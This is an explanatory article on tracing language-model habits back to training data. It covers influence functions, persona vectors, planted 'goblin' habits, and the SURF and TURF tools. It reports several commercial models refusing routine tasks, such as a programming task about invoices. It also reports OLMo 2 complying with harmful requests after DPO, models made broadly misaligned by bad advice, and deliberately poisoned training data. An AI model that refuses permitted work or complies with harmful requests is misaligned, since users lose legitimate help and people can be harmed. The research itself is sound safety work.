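Since nobody knows the true influence of most training examples, benchmarks usually plant examples and check whether a method can find them. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, trained models on the mixture, and asked each method to rank the training data by influence on unsafe answers. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of dangerous requests. A separate test asked the methods to find the documents that had taught a model a fact. These are some of the results for Llama 3.2 1B:

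| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples among look-alikes | Documents behind a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.465 |
| Gradient dot product, ignoring length (cosine) | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | not tested |
| BM25, a keyword search | not tested | not tested | 0.236 |

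The first two score columns measure how well the ranking puts unsafe examples at the top. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one about 0.01 or less. The last column is the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top 50.

All the attribution methods did far better than chance at finding unsafe examples, but they lost a lot of accuracy when safe examples looked similar, while the classifier lost hardly any. The classifier's task is easier in one respect, because it only has to recognise unsafe text, regardless of its effect on the model. Still, anyone who already knows what the suspicious examples look like may be better off with a classifier. Keyword search did badly at tracing facts because Jiao and colleagues had changed names in the documents to break the overlap in wording. Gradient methods were also poor at choosing useful training data. When Llama 3 8B trained on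 examples whose gradients resembled those of a general knowledge test, it scored 58.4% on the test, against an average of 60.2% after training on random examples.

A habit probably has many sources, which makes attribution harder. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model 50 invented facts and varied how many documents supported each one. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its top 50 documents were right. EK-FAC, another attribution method, fell from 70% to 45%.

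Yu and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the loss. The gradient of the usual loss for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a trained model gives the name "Elias" a probability of 0.99 at some point in a story. The gradient for the name is then multiplied by 0.01, even though the name is what we want to trace. Averaging over the whole document weakens its influence further. Using the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], instead removes the factor, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document avoids the averaging.

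Together, the two changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. More importantly, they helped in a retraining test on a different collection of facts. When Yu and colleagues removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and trained again, the model's accuracy on the facts fell by 46%, compared with 30% with the original scores. For TRAK, changing the loss alone increased the fall from 8% to 40%. However, these facts had one-word answers, and nobody has shown that a habit of telling lighthouse stories is as easy to locate in a few tokens.

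Different methods often disagree, which makes their lack of a common test matter more. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026), Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on 35 models, covering five fine-tuning tasks and seven base models. The methods belonged to four families, which used gradients, activations, text embeddings from a separate model, or overlapping words. In one comparison, they measured how often one method's scores predicted which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families, only pairings of word overlap with embeddings passed 65%. On general instruction data, which most resembles an assistant's training data, two of the gradient methods predicted each other's choices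 only 56% of the time.

Even those figures may overstate the agreement. Schoenegger and Roth fitted a small model to predict one method's choices from another's scores, and that model could reverse the order, so two methods that ranked every document in exactly opposite ways would predict each other perfectly. The study also doesn't show which methods are right. If a gradient method and a word search produce different lists of stories as the source of Elias, at least one list needs a retraining test before anyone relies on it.

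### The answer depends on what stays the same

MAGIC's near-perfect correlations are for one specific training run, with the starting weights and data order fixed, while most earlier methods try to predict the average result of retraining from scratch. The specific run is the right one to study when explaining why GPT-5.5 mentions goblins. But when OpenAI chooses which goblin examples to filter out before training the next model, the average matters more, and MAGIC could estimate that only by repeating the whole calculation for several runs.

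An example's influence also depends on how the data is changed. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish removing a document, changing its weight, and replacing one mixture of data with another, and warn that an estimate for one doesn't apply to the others. Deleting a lighthouse story might lead the model to write about dragons more often, while replacing it with a story about a bus driver might not.

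Influence scores from different training stages are not on the same scale. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) does not compare scores across checkpoints, because each score depends on the gradients and curvature at its own checkpoint. If a story scores 3 after supervised fine-tuning and 1 after DPO, we can't conclude that it has lost two-thirds of its influence.

### Individual effects do not add up

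Suppose a model learns the name Elias from 50 stories, and any ten of them would have been enough. Removing one story leaves 49, so the habit doesn't change, and each story has an influence of zero by the definition at the start of this section. Removing all 50 would end the habit, even though their individual influences add up to zero.

Influence functions can't represent how training examples interact, because they extend a straight line from the current model. The predicted effect of removing a group is therefore always the sum of the predicted effects of removing each member. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a term for these interactions, which improved the predictions for simple linear models. MAGIC has the same weakness even though it computes the derivative exactly, and its predictions get worse as the share of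 removed data rises from 1% to 20%.

Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a small model. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. It worked much better to keep the documents and penalise the most suspicious 2% of tokens during training, which cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

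Habits of style may be spread across especially many training examples. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual calculation. They briefly train one copy of a model to make an output more likely and another to make it less likely, then look for the training examples whose loss differs most between the two copies. To check the result, they train on the top-ranked examples for one step and measure how much the output's probability changes in either direction.

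For a model trained on Wikipedia, the top example changed the probability by 134%, while the top 20 together changed it by only 77%. For a model trained on literature, the change grew from 98% with one example to 471% with 20. Even random examples changed the literary model's probability by about 45%, but that sensitivity can't explain the growth. A verbal tic is probably more like literary style than like a fact about Paris, so there may be no single story that led a model to write about Elias.

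### When the model writes its own training data

The influence formula assumes a fixed list of training examples, but reinforcement learning doesn't have one. If we removed a goblin rollout from step 100, the model at step 101 would be slightly different and would generate different rollouts from then on. The formula treats those later rollouts as fixed, so it leaves out part of the effect of removing the first one. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a "critical gap" in research on attribution.

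Nautiyal's experiment shows how misleading the scores can be there. Nautiyal trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples first made the response possible. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, about half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing QZXBT. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the boosted rollouts and retraining cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts changed nothing. The boosted rollouts therefore seem to be a real cause for attribution methods to find.

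About 40% of the rollouts that the attribution methods ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But Nautiyal also ranked the rollouts by gradient size alone, without any reference to QZXBT, and this matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three training runs.

The training algorithm, GRPO, explains this. It scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same prompt, so if every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. The bonus created differences in reward and therefore larger gradients. The methods had found the steps at which the model was learning something, but among those steps, no method was noticeably better than chance at finding the boosted rollouts.

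Giving each rollout its own gradient did not produce reliable results. Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked an answer with QZXBT above one without it, after correcting for how fluent the answers were. In one run, the gradient method was right 62% of the time, but this fell to 53%, indistinguishable from guessing, when the same checkpoint generated a fresh set of answers. The clearest signal came from the gradient of the QZXBT token itself, which pointed in the expected direction in all three runs. In the gradient of the whole answer, the other tokens obscured this signal.

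A habit like the goblins can be traced with less computation. OpenAI compared the rewards of rollouts with and without the word, which requires no gradients. In Nautiyal's experiment, searching for high-scoring rollouts that contained QZXBT would also have found nearly all the boosted ones. This works because the cause contains the same word as the behaviour. Attribution would be most useful in reinforcement learning when the cause looks nothing like the behaviour, but Nautiyal did not test that case.

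## How can a whole behaviour be traced, and not just one sentence?

Searching training data for "goblin" works because the habit involves a particular word. No single word identifies flattery, since a model can flatter its users in thousands of answers that share no phrase or subject. A search for "lighthouse" would also miss some versions of the lighthouse story, because much the same story can be about a clockmaker called Elara. To trace habits like these, researchers need a query that represents the whole behaviour and not just one example of it.

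Tracing a behaviour from a single example can lead to irrelevant training data. In *Concept Influence*, a team led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on a dataset that included hostile opinions, then asked it about taking revenge. The model recommended violence, but its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. When the team traced that answer with ordinary influence functions, the top training examples were about legal terms, tax relief and food. A query for malice in general instead returned examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

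### Combining many answers into one query

One remedy is to average over many answers, as in the formula for a model's rate of goblin mentions. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) for a model that gave harmful answers. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Training on bad advice in one field can make a model behave badly in others, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. After this training, about 45% of the model's answers to 44 unrelated questions were harmful.

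To build the query, Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and had another model score them from 0 to 9. They subtracted the question's average score from each answer's score and used the result to weight that answer's gradient, so features common to all ten answers tended to cancel. The researchers then removed a fifth of the training data in various ways and retrained the model 12 times for each:

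| Fifth of the data removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to the WildGuard classifier | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Every example was bad advice, yet removing the least influential fifth made the model worse, presumably because the remaining examples had a stronger effect on average. WildGuard's results show that the most harmful-looking examples don't necessarily change the model most. In another test, half of the training data was good advice. WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, better than the influence scores did, but filtering by influence was at least as effective as filtering with WildGuard.

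Removing the most influential fifth of the training data left most of the behaviour in place. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), an early attempt to trace whole concepts, also found no small subset of examples that was critical to learning a concept.

A ranking may also apply to only one model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten Qwen and Llama models, and the most influential examples differed between families and sizes. Scores worked best for the model that had produced them. Even if ChatGPT and Olmo had trained on the same stories, different ones might have influenced each model most.

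### Representing a habit as a direction

Gradients are expensive to calculate, so several methods use activations instead. Each layer of a model produces a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions in this space that correspond to character traits such as flattery. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use the same basic recipe. They collect answers that show a trait and neutral answers to the same prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

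v = (average activations for answers with the trait) − (average activations for neutral answers)

Chen and colleagues also used these vectors to find training data that would strengthen a trait. They gave each training example a score called the *projection difference*:

score = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Here a(...) is the list of activations for an answer to the example's prompt, and the dot product measures how far the difference points along v. The score subtracts the model's own answer because training changes the model little when the data match what it would have written anyway. For example, if a flattering training answer measures 5 along the flattery direction and the model's own answer measures 1, the example scores 4. It would score 0 if the model's own answer also measured 5.

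*Concept Influence* puts such a direction into the influence formula. The query becomes v · a(x), which measures how strongly the trait appears in the activations for a test input x. Extra weight on a training example z changes this at the rate

−∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H⁻¹ adjusts for curvature, as before. The paper then derives the projection difference from this formula in four steps:

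1. Ignore curvature by replacing H with the identity, which leaves a plain dot product of gradients.
2. Split each gradient into two parts, one for how the loss or the trait depends on the activations and one for how the activations depend on the weights.
3. Ignore the part that involves the weights. This leaves −v · ∇ₐL(z), which measures how far training on z pushes the activations along v.
4. Estimate that push by subtracting the activations for the model's own answer from those for the training answer.

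*Concept Influence* therefore describes simple probes as first-order approximations of its method. This is a little generous, because the third step leaves out how training changes the model. The paper's comparisons also give some reason for doubt. Scores from the methods that use v were mostly closer to one another than to scores from ordinary influence functions, so the two families may be measuring different things.

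The probes are faster than ordinary influence functions, which took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples. The projection difference took 142 seconds, and the *vector filter*, a cruder version that skips the model's own answer and uses only v · a(training answer), took 57. The vector filter was therefore over 20 times faster, but the projection difference was only 8.2 times faster, because the model first has to write an answer to every training prompt. FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence* incorrectly describes both probes as over 20 times faster. None of these times include estimating the curvature, which would make the gradient methods take longer.

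The FAR.AI team tested accuracy by filtering four datasets, each half ordinary and half harmful or wrong, and then retraining. Concept Influence reduced the unwanted trait most on all four. The probes were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They did much worse when malice had to be traced to mistakes in maths problems, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely there. So the probes that need the least compute are weakest in cases where a word search doesn't help either.

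On real conversations from the OpenAssistant project, however, the vector filter did best. A model trained on only the 5% of examples the filter ranked safest scored the same for following instructions as a model trained on all of them. It scored 0.8 out of 100 for malice, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on the full dataset.

### Finding the pairs that changed OLMo 2

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri extended persona vectors to preference data in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). They studied a habit that nobody had planted. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B, an earlier member of the Olmo family, complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before, provided the requests were worded in a particular way. Since the checkpoints before and after DPO are public, the researchers could compare the two directly:

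1. They had Grok 4 write 8,000 requests and kept 150 that the SFT checkpoint refused but the DPO checkpoint sometimes answered.
2. For each request, they ran both checkpoints' answers through the SFT checkpoint, averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtracted the SFT answer's average from the DPO answer's. Averaging these differences over the 150 requests gave a behaviour vector, b.
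3. For each DPO training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's average activations from the chosen answer's, again using the SFT checkpoint. This gave a vector d for every pair.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between b and d:

cos(b, d) = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If b is (3, 4), a pair with d = (6, 8) scores 1, one with d = (4, −3) scores 0 and one with d = (−3, −4) scores −1. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result, so a pair whose answers barely differ can rank as high as one whose answers differ greatly.

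Running every answer through the same checkpoint is a sensible precaution. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning for 24 models, each trained to show a different trait, and found that a drift common to all the models accounted for about half the size of each shift. Comparing one model before and after training could therefore produce a direction that mostly reflects fine-tuning in general. With a single checkpoint, only the texts differ. The DPO answers may still differ from the SFT answers in irrelevant ways, such as length, and b will include any such difference that is consistent across the 150 requests.

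Xiao and Aranguri also checked that b affects the behaviour. When they added it to the SFT checkpoint's activations, the model began to comply with requests worded in that way, while its responses to the plain versions hardly changed.

In the five highest-ranked training pairs, the chosen answer complied with a questionable request and the rejected answer refused. The five lowest-ranked pairs had similar requests, but the chosen answer refused and the rejected answer complied. A search by subject would have returned both kinds without distinguishing them. A ranking like this would also help with the lighthouse stories, for which Hamilton and Mimno counted suspicious words only in the chosen answers, because it would separate the pairs that encourage lighthouses from those that discourage them.

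The researchers then changed the data, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint and tested each new model on 120 requests from real conversations:

| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair that used an answer from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

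Removing 8% of the pairs removed most of the behaviour, which is the best evidence that the probe found a cause. Swapping the labels had a larger effect, but swapping also trains the model to do the opposite, so the larger effect doesn't show that the probe found more of the cause. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's score on a maths test. Both changes made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

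Dropping four source models is much less selective. The answers in the dataset came from 20 models, and Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair in which one of the four had written either answer. If all 20 had contributed equally, that would be about 37% of the data. Each ranking method picked a different four models, and the best choice came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with all 150 differences separately and used the closest match.

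Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the pairs with LESS, the gradient method, and with a language model that judged how toxic each answer was. The probe's ranking worked best when they removed the top 30,000 pairs, but it did worse than both alternatives at the smallest removal size.

Once the probe was built, ranking the whole dataset took about 12 hours on an H100 processor and cost $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost $320, while the language-model judge cost $500. These figures leave out the cost of building the probe, which included finding the 150 requests. To find them, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of the 8,000 candidates from both checkpoints, with two wordings, and had a language model score the answers. That makes 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as the judge had to read to rank the entire dataset. The gradient method used the same 150 requests,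 so comparing it with the probe is fair, but the judge didn't need them.

### Predicting habits before training

A persona vector can flag suspicious data before training, but only for a trait someone has already thought of. Counting topics in the data is a poor guide to how post-training changes the model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compared the subjects in OLMo's post-training data with about 1,000 directions in which post-training had changed the model. Politics appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of the examples but matched none of the directions, while Midjourney, an image generator, appeared in only about 0.1% and matched three.

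Bhalla and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, instead look for concepts that distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones. They used Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, which contains about 260,000 pairs, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through SFT but not DPO. They ran the answers through the model and passed its activations to a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept. They then grouped features that tended to fire together into 814 clusters.

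For each pair of answers and each cluster, the method calculates

u = (features active only in the chosen answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / (features in the cluster)

A feature counts as active if it fires on more than 1% of an answer's tokens. If a cluster has ten features, of which four are active only in the chosen answer and one only in the rejected answer, u is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. The researchers then sort the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts in either answer and, for each group, subtract the average u outside it from the average inside it. A large positive difference suggests that DPO will strengthen the cluster's concept on that kind of subject.

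Subtracting the outside average corrects for general differences, such as chosen answers being longer, but it can also hide verbal tics. If chosen answers mentioned goblins more often by the same amount on every subject, the inside and outside averages would be equal and the difference would be zero.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9). However, the test prompts came from Dolci, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts answers to requests unlike those in the training data.

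A second version of the method looks for changes that depend on the prompt, such as flattery only in answers about physics. Its R² was 0.58. The researchers note that the groups of prompts it finds often make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. Goodfire's summary for a general audience, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives the 0.9 but not the 0.58. Goodfire sells access to these tools through its Silico platform, so an independent replication would be valuable.

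Even the weaker predictions revealed behaviours that few people would have thought to test for. DPO on Dolci made the model praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics and invent links when people asked for help with sensitive problems. It also made the model readily write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. In the training pairs for those requests, the chosen answer contained the scene and the rejected one was a polite refusal.

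### Planting goblins and removing them

Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a goblin habit so that they could check their methods against a known cause. They rewrote about 5% of the answers in the SFT data to include goblins, and replaced about 5% of the DPO pairs with pairs in which only the chosen answer mentioned goblins. The trained model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to standard test questions. Sarcoidosis, for example, is a disease that causes clumps of cells in the lungs. When asked to explain it to a five-year-old, the model described "tiny, sneaky goblins" making clumps in a pillow.

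The SFT examples were necessary because preference training has little to strengthen in a model that hardly ever mentions goblins. The researchers could do without them only by using DPO settings that damaged the model's general abilities. This fits the idea that ChatGPT already had some tendency to mention goblins before the Nerdy reward amplified it.

The researchers then tried four ways of keeping DPO from teaching the habit. Each used the same poisoned pairs. All four substantially reduced the goblins, but their results on other habits differed:

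| Intervention | What changes during DPO | Results on other habits |
|---|---|---|
| Token filtering | Training ignores words that a goblin detector flags | Among the best for excess formatting, weaker for diffuse traits such as formality |
| Reward shaping | The score falls when an answer contains goblins | Among the best for formatting, and the most consistent at restoring refusals of harmful requests |
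| Activation steering | The researchers add a goblin direction to the model's activations | Less effective for refusals, though better when applied to the rejected answers |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt asks for goblins during training but not afterwards | No consistent improvement in refusals |

It may seem odd that asking for goblins during training leads to fewer of them later. If the prompt already asks for goblins, the model doesn't need to change its general behaviour to make the goblin answer likely. Bhalla and colleagues express this by adding a term to the DPO loss:

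L = −log σ(Δ + λg)

As before, Δ measures how much training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The quantity g measures how much the request for goblins favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, and λ is the weight given to g. The strength of the update is proportional to 1 − σ(Δ + λg). At the start of training Δ is 0, so an ordinary pair with g = 0 gets a factor of 0.5. If λg is 3 for a goblin pair, its factor is about 0.05, and the pair has only a tenth of its usual effect. However, the formula weakens everything the pair would teach, including whatever was good about the chosen answer. The version for activation steering works the same way.

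The same tools can also strengthen a trait. When the researchers used reward shaping to make a model more playful, its playfulness rose with the weight they gave that trait, while its general ability fell roughly in proportion. A developer who wants a nerdy personality could use this relationship to choose how much ability to give up for it.

The goblin test is weaker as evidence that the method would find an unknown habit. *Predictive Data Debugging* says that Goodfire used its pipeline to identify the goblins as well as remove them. But for the removal experiments it describes, the researchers built their goblin detector from answers they had asked another model to write with and without goblins, so they already knew what to look for. In a convincing test of discovery, one team would plant a habit and another would search for it without being told what it was.

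### Habits that were only partly fixed

Bhalla and colleagues targeted bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes one at a time, but with most methods, removing one often reduced others. The detectors seem to have picked up a general decorative style. Detectors based on single features from the sparse autoencoder were more selective but removed less of the habit they targeted. Using a direction built from playful answers to remove a real goblin habit might likewise remove jokes.

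Habits that appear only in certain contexts were harder to fix. The researchers tried to reduce four of them: flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, invented links, and recognising which benchmark a question came from. The best interventions reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and invented links were still more common than before DPO.

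Deleting the obvious examples may not be enough to remove a behaviour, as the fan fiction case shows. Bhalla and colleagues filtered matching examples out of the DPO data, but DPO still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They then found a much larger group of such examples in the SFT data. They think SFT had already taught the behaviour and that other preference pairs, perhaps about ordinary fan fiction, kept strengthening it. If so, OpenAI could filter every mention of goblins out of its preference data and still see the habit grow, as long as earlier training had established it and rewards for playfulness remained.

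### Is a planted habit a fair stand-in?

Planted habits may be easier to detect than natural ones, especially when they are added through a short period of training on nothing else. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) by planting three harmless quirks in small OLMo and Gemma models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines in any military context.

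The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that all the versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with four tools that examine activations. The results varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the model, and no training method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect. Quirks worked into OLMo's normal DPO data were often harder to detect than those added afterwards. Quirks learned by imitating another model's answers were usually much harder still.

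This is a concern for real habits, because imitation is one of the main ways they may spread. But Szablewski and colleagues tested whether tools could detect a quirk inside a model, not whether the tools could trace it to training data, so their results apply only indirectly to the methods in this section.

Bhalla and colleagues made their experiment less artificial by mixing their goblin pairs into a full post-training dataset, but the pairs were still unusually clean. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, with instructions that differed only in whether to include goblins, whereas ChatGPT's goblins probably came with other kinds of playfulness. The planted habit was also far more common than the real one seems to have been, which made it easier to find.

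The OLMo 2 experiment is stronger evidence in this respect, because nobody planted the behaviour and retraining confirmed much of the attribution. But it tested refusals, which are a large and deliberate part of post-training. Nobody seems to have run the same test on a natural recurring preference.

Olmo's habit of writing lighthouse stories would be a good behaviour to trace, if DPO made such stories more common. Researchers could build a behaviour vector from stories written before and after DPO, then use it to choose which preference pairs to remove before training again.

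## How do accidental patterns in fine-tuning data become habits?

Tülu 3, a family of chatbots from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), often ends its solutions to maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The habit is harmless, and researchers have traced it more completely than the goblins or the lighthouse keeper. They know which instruction put the phrase into the training data, which questions bring it out, and what happens when they retrain the model without it.

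In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the prompts they used to make their data. They wanted more maths examples for supervised fine-tuning, so they had GPT-4o write problems for many invented people, such as a machine learning researcher, to keep the problems varied. They then had GPT-4o solve each problem and end with a fixed line giving the final answer and then "I hope it is correct". One of their maths tests uses the same wording, presumably because a fixed ending helps software find the answer.

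The developers deliberately put the phrase in the data, but they probably didn't plan which questions it would become attached to. Their prompt for writing problems allowed at most two sub-problems, and GPT-4o evidently often wrote two. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found the resulting pattern in over 100,000 examples. When a problem had parts numbered 1 and 2, the answer contained the phrase 93% of the time.

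Researchers call the general problem *chunky post-training*. Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each with its own purpose. Tülu 3's SFT data, for example, combines 19 datasets with 939,344 examples in total. Each dataset also has its own vocabulary, layout and type of question. Because these features appear alongside whatever the dataset is meant to teach, the model can learn to respond to them too.

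A small calculation shows why. About 11% of all the examples contain the phrase. Suppose a model ignores the form of the question and always gives the phrase a probability of 11%. After a two-part maths problem, where the phrase really appears 93% of the time, its average loss at that point is

−0.93 × ln(0.11) − 0.07 × ln(0.89) ≈ 2.06

If the model uses the two-part form as a cue and gives the phrase a probability of 93%, the average loss falls to about 0.25, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the model towards using the cue. It does the same with any feature of a prompt that helps predict the answer, whether or not anyone intended the connection.

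### Searching for misplaced behaviour

A harmless phrase is easy to spot, but many habits are ordinary behaviour in the wrong place, such as writing code when nobody asked for it. Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find them. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models:

1. A researcher describes a behaviour and when it is out of place.
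2. SURF picks up to five features from a long list, such as "the query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them.
3. The model under test answers, and another model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly the behaviour is out of place.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and adds up the scores for each feature. Features with higher totals are more likely to appear in the next round.

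Suppose the saved prompts scored 90, 80 and 70, and the first two mentioned money. The feature "mentions money" would have a weight of 170, the sum of those two scores, and a feature found only in the third would have a weight of 70. Each round tries about 360 new prompts, and the search gradually concentrates on whatever sets off the behaviour.

SURF tested Tülu 3 and six commercial models from 2025 and found strange answers from all seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with a routine programming task that mentioned invoices and vouchers. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

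SURF's percentages describe prompts chosen to make the model fail. In the test for unjustified refusals, all 75 of the final prompts produced one from Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, but only 1% did from Opus. SURF had selected those prompts from thousands of candidates, so the results don't show how often users see such refusals. The failures weren't flukes, because when the researchers reworded the most effective prompts and sampled 100 answers to each version, the models typically still failed tens of percent of the time.

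Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made the Claude failures much rarer but didn't eliminate them. The list of features came from Tülu 3's training prompts, so SURF may be better at finding Tülu's habits than those of other models.

### From a strange answer back to the data

Murray and colleagues could not trace the habits of Claude or GPT-5.1, because those models' training data is private. They could do so for Tülu 3, using a second tool called TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features). First, a language model lists ten features of the prompt and ten of the response for every SFT example. Software then sorts the prompt features into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same thing. Given a strange answer, TURF works backwards:

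1. One language model describes the answer without knowing what is wrong with it, and a second picks the features most responsible for the problem.
2. TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data.
3. It looks up the prompts that went with those responses and counts how often each group of prompt features appears.
4. Among the features of the strange prompt, the one with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

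For "I hope it is correct", the response feature was a polite closing phrase expressing hope about the answer. The suspected trigger was a question with two connected maths problems.

TURF finds examples that resemble the behaviour, without using gradients or activations. These may differ from the examples that changed the model. TURF also doesn't compare its counts with a baseline, so a feature found in most prompts could get a high count without being a trigger. The missing baseline matters less when a count is very high, because an average group, which contains about 376 features, would appear by chance less than once among 1,000 examples.

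A more serious limitation is that TURF searched only the SFT data. It always returns the closest match, so if a habit came from preference data, TURF could still point to an SFT dataset that had little to do with the habit.

A different method had already found the same phrase without starting from a strange answer. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder to label the concepts in each prompt and response across 10,000 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data. They then searched for pairs of concepts that often appeared together but had little to do with each other. Maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts often appeared with "hope" in the responses. A language model given the same data did not find the connection.

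Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to see what triggered the phrase. Tülu 3 used it when a question had several parts and featured a character, even in some coding questions. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, built on the same base model, never used it. The link to characters probably comes from the invented people in the original prompts. If so, a technique for making the problems more varied gave the model another cue for the same closing line.

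### Changing the data and training again

In a retraining test, Murray and colleagues trained models on mixtures of two-part maths examples, varying how many kept the phrase and how many had it deleted. When no example contained the phrase, the trained model never used it, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the tic. In the other runs, the model used the phrase more often as the researchers added examples with it, and less often as they added examples without it.

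If half of otherwise similar fine-tuning examples end with a particular phrase, the loss is lowest when the model gives that phrase a probability of one half. Developers could therefore weaken the habit by adding enough similar examples without the phrase, instead of finding and deleting every example that has it.

A second retraining test examined a more harmful habit. Tülu 3's data includes CoCoNot, a set of 10,983 prompts that the model should refuse or challenge. About 250 of them are questions about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers correct the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to deny real inventions too. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't.

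Murray and colleagues reduced these false denials by removing some of the 250 examples or by adding correctly answered questions about real inventions. In every run, the models still rejected over 90% of the false inventions. If some of those runs used none of the 250 examples, the examples taught the models little except to make false denials.

Removing the rest of CoCoNot also made false denials less common. Its other examples apparently made the model more likely to contradict users in general, and training on the invention questions then focused that tendency on a particular kind of question. Searching the data only for questions about inventions would therefore have found only part of the cause.

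The habit was also weaker when other exchanges came before the question, even if the assistant had corrected false inventions in them. Murray and colleagues suggest that Tülu 3 had learned the pattern from short, isolated questions and didn't fully apply it in longer conversations. Tests that send one question at a time may therefore exaggerate how often people encounter such a habit.

Claude Haiku's trouble with sums could have a similar origin, in examples that taught it to correct mistakes. It denied that 2+5=7 in all 20 of its answers to "Does 2+5=7?" but in none of its 20 answers to "Would 2+5=7?" An accidental cue might be expected to cause this sensitivity to wording, but outsiders can't check without Anthropic's training data.

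### A few hundred examples can be enough

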